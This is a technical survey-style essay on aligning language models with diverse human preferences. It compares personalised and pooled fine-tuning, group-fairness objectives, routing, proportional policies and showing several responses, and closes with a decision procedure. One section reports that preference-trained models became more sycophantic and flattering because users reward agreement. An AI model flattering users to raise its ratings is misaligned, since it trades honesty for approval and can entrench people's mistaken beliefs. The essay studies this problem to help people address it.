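Few people make enough choices to train a model of their own, so individual models share most of their parameters. The best recent test with real users is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations, using a method called P-DPO. The method learns a set of shared components and a short list of weights for each person. The weighted components form ten artificial tokens, which the system places before the person's prompt. Part of the training loss uses these personal tokens, and the rest uses a generic set that can serve new users.

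Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model was fine-tuned for the individual participant, one was trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, one was the original Llama model, and one had a description of the user in its prompt.

| Model | Users' favourite first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
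|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on pooled preferences, and personalisation added about 1.5 points. The estimated odds imply that users choosing between the two fine-tuned models' first responses would pick the personalised model's about 53% of the time. When users ranked the models after longer conversations, the difference in how often each came first was not statistically significant.

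This small gain may understate what personalisation can do. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can already adapt to people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. PRISM's responses are also a limitation, because a personal model could hardly learn preferences that its users had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues used these responses to try to teach models to favour traditional, secular, security-minded or self-expressive answers. Four standard methods all struggled because the responses differed too little on these values. All four did much better with varied responses that one model had written together as a set.

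Simulated users are a poor substitute for real participants in this kind of experiment. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Even when it was also given the person's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulation recovered the rough order of the four models but wrongly put pooled fine-tuning ahead of personal fine-tuning, the most relevant comparison here.

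### An ensemble that matches the split

Four of the authors of the survey by Halpern and colleagues proposed a design in 2025 that needs neither labels nor a record of who made which choice. It fits a small set of reward models so that, on every pair, the share of rewards preferring A matches the share of annotators preferring A:

Σₖ wₖ · [rₖ(A) > rₖ(B)] ≈ P(A over B)

The bracket equals 1 if reward k scores A higher and 0 otherwise, and the weights wₖ add up to one. If 60% of annotators prefer A, rewards with about 60% of the weight should score A higher. The weighted rewards can also represent majority cycles. Three equally weighted rewards with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce the original three-annotator cycle exactly, even though each reward is consistent.

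The ensemble need not be large. If each of k rewards copied a randomly chosen annotator, the typical error on a pair would be at most 1/(2√k), which is 10 percentage points with 25 rewards and 5 with 100. A fitted ensemble can have a smaller error than a random draw.

But matching the split on each pair doesn't guarantee that the individual rewards resemble real people. If every pair splits 50–50, an ensemble with the rankings ABC and CBA fits perfectly, and so does one with the rankings BAC and CAB.

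### How many comparisons each person must make

Suppose annotators care equally about two things, jokes and length. In population X, half want short answers with jokes and half want long, serious ones. In population Y, half want long answers with jokes and half want short, serious ones.

| | Prefer joking to serious | Prefer short to long | Prefer both joking and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population X | 50% | 50% | 50% |
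| Population Y | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these populations, but one is not, however many people take part, because each population consists of two halves with exactly opposite preferences.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, generalise this result. They assume that each response has a list of known features and that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them. Let q be the difference between two responses' features, scaled to length one, and let Q(q) be the share of annotators who prefer the first response. If the developer can ask about differences in every direction, then

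average weights = (1/c) · mean over q of [Q(q) · q]

where c depends only on the number of features. To see why, take one annotator and add up every direction q that they favour. The sideways parts cancel, leaving an arrow that points along the annotator's own weights. Averaging over people gives the average weights, so one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

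To learn how tastes vary, the developer needs Q(q, q′), the share of people who favour both q and q′:

average products of weights = (1/c²) · mean over q, q′ of [Q(q, q′) · q q′ᵀ]

Two comparisons per person can show, for example, whether people who like jokes also like short answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights, so more complicated patterns don't require more comparisons per person. Single answers determine all the averages of odd order, such as the average of a weight or of its cube, and pairs of answers determine those of even order. A single graded answer per person, which records whether they strongly prefer a response, is also enough for almost any threshold of "strongly".

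*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* showed that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every annotator's weights the same total length, so that nobody cares more than anyone else overall. Their result depends heavily on that assumption, and real annotators differ in how much they care and in what they mean by "much better".

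Most datasets easily exceed two judgments per person:

| Data | People | Average judgments per person |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | about 800 rankings, if one person ranked each prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 choices of a favourite |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 46 ratings, from about five conversations |

The more common problem is that the developer has discarded the record of who made each choice. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend releasing each annotator's choices. The makers of HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, eventually did so.

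Two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types exist and how common they are, but not which type a particular person is. Chidambaram and colleagues show that identifying a person's type requires a number of varied comparisons that grows with the number of features. Language models use thousands of features, so 65 choices are far too few, and models of individuals have to rely on a small number of shared components.

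### Using the groups' rewards

The simplest use of separate models is routing, which sends each user to one policy. The developer can let users choose a policy, assign them one by a label, or apply the first step of EM-DPO to their past choices. Halpern and colleagues list other uses that don't require identifying the user. A system can show one answer from each policy, write a statement that all groups might accept, or pick a policy at random each time. Picking at random keeps some variety, but it gives the minority's answer to random users rather than specifically to the people who want it.

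Often the developer wants a single policy that treats the groups fairly. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers the groups, fits a reward to each, and trains the policy to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible:

max over π of min over k of E[rₖ(response from π)]

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the expected reward it would get from its own best policy minus what it gets from the shared one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* favours a third target, the average reward across user types, which requires extra information about the annotators.

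These rules can pick three different responses. Suppose group 1 has 70% of users and group 2 has 30%:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward for group 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Lowest group's reward | 0.0 | 0.2 | **0.3** |
| Largest regret | 0.3 | **0.2** | 0.7 |

Max-min picks C, which costs group 1 most of its benefit in order to raise group 2 from 0.2 to 0.3.

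A more basic difficulty is that max-min depends on where each group's zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine. A Bradley-Terry fit determines only the differences between scores, so adding 0.5 to all of group 2's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it changes the max-min choice from C to B. The developer therefore has to choose each group's zero. Regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels. It still depends on the scale of each group's scores, so a group whose members choose less consistently will have smaller score differences and less influence.

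To minimise the largest regret, Chidambaram and colleagues start with equal weights for the groups and train a policy. They then repeatedly measure each group's regret, raise the weights of groups with high regret, and retrain. This reduced the worst group's regret from 3.18 under pooled training to 1.73 in the poll experiment, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

Combining the groups by majority vote can bring back cycles. If the members of each group agree, a vote weighted by group size produces the same cycles as pooling the annotators. Giving each group one vote can also create a cycle that the pooled data doesn't have. For example, if groups with 60%, 20% and 20% of annotators have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the pooled majority matches the largest group's ranking, but the three group votes form a cycle.

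Averages, minimums and regrets cannot produce a cycle, because they give each response a single number. But calculating them requires comparing the strength of different groups' preferences, which a majority vote does not use.

### Poor labels, small groups and wrong assignments

Demographic labels are convenient but are often poor predictors of what someone wants from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about responses that expressed different values. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. A separate model for France would therefore still pool people with opposite preferences.

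Kirk and colleagues tested labels more directly by listing facts such as the user's age, gender and employment status in models' prompts. These models got an average rating of 52, compared with about 59 for the original model and 65 for personal fine-tuning. A fuller profile that drew on past conversations raised the rating to 59, no better than the original model. Models with user descriptions scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, and people preferred longer ones. The result concerns prompts, and a reward model trained on each group's choices might do better. Participants rated the acceptability of systems that learn from explicit ratings and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for systems that infer preferences from personal characteristics or chat history.

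Finer groups fit people better but leave less data for each group. PRISM has samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, while the other 33 country studies average about 27 people and 1,200 ratings each. That is very little data for training a reward model, and dividing each country by age or religion would soon leave groups of two or three. Sharing parameters helps, as in P-DPO, where every user's data improve the common components. But a small group with unusual preferences may need a component that the model would not learn from the rest of the data.

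Wrong assignments are most likely when groups differ only slightly. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would make a given choice, and the developer assigns each person to the group that fits most of their choices. After five choices, 32% of people are in the wrong group. This falls to 15% after 25 choices and about 5% after 65, the average in Community Alignment. In practice, many choices have nothing to do with what separates the groups, so more people will be misassigned. A mixture model's probabilities at least show which assignments are doubtful, and the developer can give those users a generic policy.

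### Noise mistaken for taste

A flexible personal model is fitted to all of a person's choices, so it can treat careless or arbitrary ones as preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 involved material, such as greetings, on which people would have no real preference. Another 14 involved questions that a person could reasonably judge in more than one way.

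Such noise may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A mixture model could easily find a "permissive" group here that consists partly of people without settled views. However, some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

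Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so a developer cannot use them to screen out unreliable annotators. Repeating a small share of the questions is a better check and adds little work.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these errors need different treatment depending on their cause, in response to the common suggestion that a richer statistical model, with a separate noise level for each annotator, could absorb them. In their view, the developer should discard answers from people with no preference and rewrite confusing questions, but keep real disagreement. They add that repeated questions don't detect differences in interpretation, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while disagreeing with people who read it as "supportive". This may not matter much for a personal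 model, since a person who reads the word that way probably does want informative answers.

Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that suggests most disagreement is more than noise. Over 30% of examples had disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Even so, an annotator can answer carefully and still have no lasting taste for a separate model to serve.

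### Models that tell people what they want to hear

People reward agreement and flattery, so a model that learns from their ratings will agree and flatter more. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, an AI grader scored the conversations on ten-point scales. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy, 0.63 points higher on inclination to act like a friend, and 0.46 points higher on specificity. With response length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a 2.3-point higher user rating, and each extra point of specificity with a 4.9-point higher one. These figures suggest that greater specificity added about 2.2 points to the ratings and greater sycophancy about 1.1. Most of what users liked was therefore probably useful, but a noticeable part was flattery.

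The increase in sycophancy was measured across personal and pooled fine-tuning combined, so it is a problem with preference training in general and doesn't show that personal models flatter more. Personalisation could still make the consequences worse. A pooled model is trained on the preferences of people who disagree with one another, which limits how far it can side with any of them on a contested question. A personal model doesn't have this limit, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. The experiment's conversations were too short to measure these effects.

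One remedy is to limit what a model may personalise. A developer could use individual preferences to set tone, length and level of detail, and use pooled or expert judgments to assess accuracy and decide when the model should challenge a user's claim. This would give up some of the benefit of personalisation on political and moral questions, where people's values differ most and the risk of the model just agreeing with them is greatest.

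## Choosing between a pooled target and separate models

Separate models are worth their cost if they give more people an answer they want than one pooled model would. A crude way to compare the two options is to count how many people get their first choice under each.

### First choices in three populations

In a near-consensus population, 95% of people like A best and 5% like B best. In a 60–40 split, 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. In a rotation, 40% rank them A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how many people get their first choice under each method:

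| Method | Near-consensus | 60–40 split | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's response | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Equilibrium of the pooled preference game | 95% | 60% | 34.5% |
| Random answer that matches the group shares | 90.5% | 52% | 34.5% |
| Per-group models with routing accuracy q | q | q | q |

The rotation has no majority response, so the first row uses A, which has the most first choices. Reward training on evenly sampled pairs would instead favor B, which has the highest Borda score. With B, 35% of people would get their first choice.

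In the rotation, the equilibrium calculated earlier gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The average chance of getting one's favourite is therefore 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 34.5%. Matching the group shares gives the same average, as it does for any three rotating groups that form a cycle. However, each group's chance depends on the method. The 35% group gets its favourite 20% of the time from the equilibrium and 35% of the time from matching.

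Routing accuracy, q, is the share of users who get their own group's favourite. In the 60–40 split, routing beats giving everyone the majority's response only if q exceeds 0.6, while in the rotation 0.4 is enough. The 95% threshold in the near-consensus case applies only if the dissenting 5% have their own model. If they are scattered across groups that all mostly favour A, every group's model gives A, so routing errors don't change the response.

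A router with no information about individual users can reach 60% in the split by sending everyone to the majority's model. It needs such information to raise the average. The average also doesn't show which group gains. If q is 0.55 for both groups, the overall share falls from 60% to 55%, but the minority's share rises from zero to 55% while the majority's falls from 100% to 55%. A developer who cares most about the minority might accept that tradeoff.

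### How accurate routing is likely to be

Routing can fail because the system assigns the user to the wrong group or because the group's model picks a response the group doesn't prefer. Suppose there are two responses, the system identifies the right group for 80% of users, and each group's model picks its group's favourite 80% of the time. Then q is only 68%, including the 4% of cases in which the two mistakes cancel out.

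*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the response that suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Models with no information about the person also did better than chance, because some responses suit nearly everyone. Gemini's scores therefore overstate how much information about the person helps.

Results on real preference data are less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model with a shared part and a personal correction for each annotator. On comparisons from 200 Community Alignment annotators, the shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model. The personal corrections did not improve predictions further, even for people with more than 200 comparisons.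 For new users with five comparisons each, they made predictions 1.2 points worse. They showed no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With simulated users whose tastes differed sharply, personal scores predicted 91% of choices and a single shared score predicted 52%. The method still matched only about half of these users to their own tastes rather than someone else's, though this is far better than chance with so many users. The results on real data may mean that people's tastes differ little on these prompts, or that the model's features don't capture the differences.

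Reported accuracy can also be far too high. The released code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, appeared to predict about 98% of choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that it formatted every rejected response differently from the chosen one, so a model could identify the rejected response without learning anything about preferences. After they corrected this, accuracy fell to about 59%.

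People's preferences seem stable enough to be worth learning. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that the participants had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied. But in hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription, participants offered only $0.10 more for the personally tuned model than for the pooled one.

A developer should therefore measure q with real users, on prompts where the groups' favourites differ, rather than assume it is well above 60%. An AI judge is a poor substitute for real users because it may side with one group. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points.

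### How often the choice matters

Separate models can help only on prompts that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators chose different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting disagreements with only slight preferences. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

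The larger figures probably overstate how often the population is closely divided. If 80% of people would choose the same response, a panel of four will still disagree 59% of the time.

Disagreement between known groups is harder to establish. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Jha considers this rate a minimum because these are the easier comparisons, but it doesn't show that the two groups have different preferences. If 80% of each group favoured the same response on every comparison, pairs of annotators who agreed with each other would still choose the opposite winner from the other group's pair about 11% of the time.

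To weigh the three populations, let d be the share of prompts that are divided, and let c be the share of those with no Condorcet winner. Suppose the divided prompts with a winner look like the 60–40 split, those without one look like the rotation, and group models agree on all other prompts. Compared with always giving the most popular response, routing then changes the share of people who get their first choice by

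d × (q − 0.6 + 0.2c)

The earlier estimate put c at about 2%. The table shows the gain from routing, in percentage points, for that rate and for the 26% that Todd and Volić found in mostly small online polls:

| Divided prompts (d) | No Condorcet winner (c) | q = 55% | q = 70% | q = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2% | −0.5 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| 11% | 26% | 0.0 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| 39% | 2% | −1.8 | +4.1 | +9.9 |
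| 39% | 26% | +0.1 | +5.9 | +11.8 |

The cycle rate, c, hardly affects the decision. Raising it from 2% to 26% lowers the accuracy that routing needs from 59.6% to about 55%. The designers' rankings from Zhu and colleagues suggest a rate of about 8%, which would put the threshold at 58.4%. Whether routing gains or loses depends on q, and the share of divided prompts determines by how much.

The size of the majority matters more than cycles do. If the typical split is 75–25 instead of 60–40, routing needs to be right more than 75% of the time on prompts with a Condorcet winner. Based on the evidence above, few current systems would be that accurate.

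The choice between the two pooled methods makes even less difference to this count. With 39% of prompts divided and c at 2%, the equilibrium and the most popular response differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. The equilibrium's advantage is that, in a rotation, no alternative beats it on average.

### Matching the population's split

Instead of routing users, a developer can train one policy to give each answer about as often as people favour it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment and show how to approximate it from pooled preferences alone. For each response y, let u(y) be the smallest share of annotators who prefer it to any one rival. No more than that share can have y as their favourite, because people prefer their favourite to every rival. The policy then gives each response in proportion to this upper limit:

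π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the rotation, 65% prefer A to B but only 40% prefer A to C, so the limit u(A) is 0.40. The limits for B and C are 0.35 and 0.25. The three limits add up to one, so the policy reproduces the three camps' shares exactly. When annotators split 60–40 between two responses, the policy gives the more popular one 60% of the time and the other 40%.

The rule works less well when a compromise is available. In the 60–40 split with three responses, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The policy gives A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each, although B is nobody's favourite. Only 37% of people get their first choice, compared with 52% under exact matching. The rule cannot avoid this error, because the same pooled preferences could come from a population in which B is the favourite of 40%. In that population, 40% rank the responses B, A, C, another 40%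 rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them A, B, C.

Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. Monotonicity means a response never loses probability when people rank it higher. Pareto efficiency means the policy favours a response everyone prefers. Their two new axioms concern groups of people who share a favourite. One guarantees that the probability of each group's favourite is at least α times the group's share of the population. The value of α can vary with the population, and α = 1 would make probabilities match shares exactly. The other axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so a group with 40% of the population cannot raise it above 70%.

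Reward training and NLHF both fail the two new axioms because each can give a large minority's favourite zero probability. A method that always chooses a Condorcet winner can also do this, so it can't satisfy the proportionality axiom. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that gradually moves the policy from proportional answers to a single answer, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

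One test of this trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward training and NLHF chose films that people preferred to a random one about 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but gave some groups' favourites no probability. The proportional policy's choices were preferred to a random film only 60% of the time, but it gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share of the probability.

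The results with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less encouraging. When simulated annotators chose among ten colours, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the starting model, against 86% for DPO, and its α was 0.09. On more realistic prompts, its win rate was about one percentage point lower than DPO's. Its α was 0.50 against DPO's 0.38 when groups differed in preferred style, but 0.14 against 0.13 when they differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences on those prompts and classified the answers, so these experiments don't show whether real minorities would notice a benefit.

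Under the assumptions in the routing table, even exact matching lowers the share of people who get their first choice by about five or six percentage points. On near-consensus prompts it loses 4.5 points because it occasionally gives people an answer that almost nobody wants. Its advantage is fairness over many prompts, since a 40% minority sometimes gets the answer it prefers. A developer who wants that fairness can avoid the rule's errors by asking annotators for their favourite response, as Community Alignment did, because first choices show the group shares directly.

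### Offering several responses

A developer can also show several responses and let the user choose, which doesn't require knowing the user's group. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a system that draws k responses from a policy. They prove that for any k, there is a policy for which, on average, at least k/(k + 1) of people like one of the k responses at least as much as any given rival response. The guaranteed minimum is half of people with one response, two-thirds with two and 80% with four.

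The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response and a randomly chosen person picks the best. If all the players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching to another response, so a rival response beats k draws from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Cai and Zheng also show that no method can guarantee more in general.

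This guarantee is weaker than giving that share of people their favourite. If ten responses are each the favourite of a tenth of the population, two responses can include the favourite of at most 20%. The guarantee is only that no more than a third of people would prefer any single alternative to both responses.

Drawing repeatedly from the ordinary NLHF policy doesn't achieve this. In the 60–40 split, that policy gives A every time, so 40% of people still prefer C after a hundred draws. With a 51–49 split, 49% still would. In general, drawing more times from that policy cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above one half.

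If A and C are the only possible responses, each draw from the new policy for two draws gives A about 55% of the time. About 76% of people then see their favourite among the two, compared with 60% under NLHF. Always showing both responses would reach 100%. Asking a model to write varied responses together, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, is a practical way to get closer to this. They found that the English answers of 21 models matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed, so independent draws will often omit what a minority wants.

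Cai and Zheng have not yet tested their method on a language model. A policy designed for several responses is a poor choice when the user sees only one, because the guarantee for a single draw from a policy designed for three is 25%, compared with 50% for NLHF. Users may also not want to read several answers. If an automated selector chooses for them, the system again depends on predicting what each user wants, so the threshold for q still applies.

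### How much a second choice costs

Counting only first choices treats every other answer as a failure, but people may be content with more than one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three raters marked three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79.4%), at least two of the three raters accepted two or more responses.

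That figure is less informative than it looks because each prompt had only three raters. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses in general and doesn't show that they agreed about particular ones.

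In the individual ratings, participants accepted more than one of the three responses in 70% of cases. If each person's favourite was among those they accepted, they also accepted about half of the others. Giving someone another group's favourite would then leave them without an acceptable answer only about half the time. Every gain and loss in the routing table would therefore shrink by about half, but the accuracy required for routing would stay the same.

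On average, the most accepted response to each prompt satisfied 89% of its raters. This overstates how often new users would accept it, because the same three people both selected the response and judged it. Independent ratings would have produced 86% by chance. A new user would probably accept the selected response between 65% and 89% of the time, whereas participants found at least one of the three responses acceptable 98% of the time. Perfectly matching responses to people could therefore help between 9% and 33% of the time on prompts like these.

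The researchers chose sensitive topics and sought responses with different stances, so the possible gain on everyday prompts may be smaller. Chua and colleagues also warn that 20 participants cannot represent Malaysia. A developer could repeat the exercise cheaply by adding an "acceptable or not" question to ordinary comparisons.

### When everyone must get the same answer

Some answers have to be the same for everyone who reads them, such as a company's published policy, a message in a group conversation or a summary that colleagues will rely on. Random answers are also unsuitable in these cases, which rules out proportional matching and an equilibrium that mixes responses.

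If the majorities form a cycle, the developer still has to pick one response. A reasonable choice is the response whose worst defeat is smallest. In the rotation this is A, which loses to C by 60–40, while B loses to A by 65–35 and C loses to B by 75–25. Kim and colleagues' method gives the same result when β is very large.

One answer can sometimes include what each side wants. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An answer that explains both dates should satisfy most people who would have given only one. The compromise response B in the 60–40 split might do the same, even though a majority prefers A.

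Disagreement about refusing on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the divided MultiPref comparisons that *Diverging Preferences* examined by hand. The paper notes that developers often want one consistent policy for these cases, such as refusing if any users think the model should. That policy gives a small minority a veto, which neither majority rule nor the equilibrium would do. It may be justified when a harmful answer affects people other than the user, but developers cannot determine that from the annotators' votes.

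People who prefer different styles rarely need to receive the same answer. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the divided comparisons in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. A setting for length or layout could resolve many of these without a separate model. About a fifth of the divided comparisons involved an unclear prompt, where the better response may be to ask what the user meant. *Diverging Preferences* shows that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, so benchmarks that use them can penalise a model for asking.

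### A decision procedure

1. If everyone must get the same answer, train toward the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. Switch to a compromise if a large minority finds the majority's response unacceptable and nearly everyone accepts the compromise. If the same people lose on prompt after prompt, use a target that protects the worst-off group.

2. If answers may differ and the disagreement is about style or an unclear request, offer a setting or ask a question. Consider separate models if users who choose the same settings and clarify their requests still want different answers.

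3. For the remaining divided prompts, measure q with real users on prompts that the system has not seen. Use separate models if q is clearly higher than the average share of first choices that the pooled answer gets, which is about 60% when splits are typically 60–40. Go back to the pooled model if users rate it as highly in a blind comparison, or if the advantage disappears on new prompts.

4. If q is too low, show several deliberately varied responses when users have time to choose. Return to one response if they rarely choose anything but the most popular one, or if their choices make routing accurate enough to replace the list.

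5. If the system can show only one response and cannot predict what the user wants, keep the pooled target. Use a proportional policy only if minorities value getting their way some of the time more than the majority minds losing. Choose a game-based target for its handling of cycles only if panels of around 100 annotators find no Condorcet winner on a substantial share of prompts, perhaps one divided prompt in ten. It may still be worth using for other reasons, such as better results in a fair comparison with reward training.
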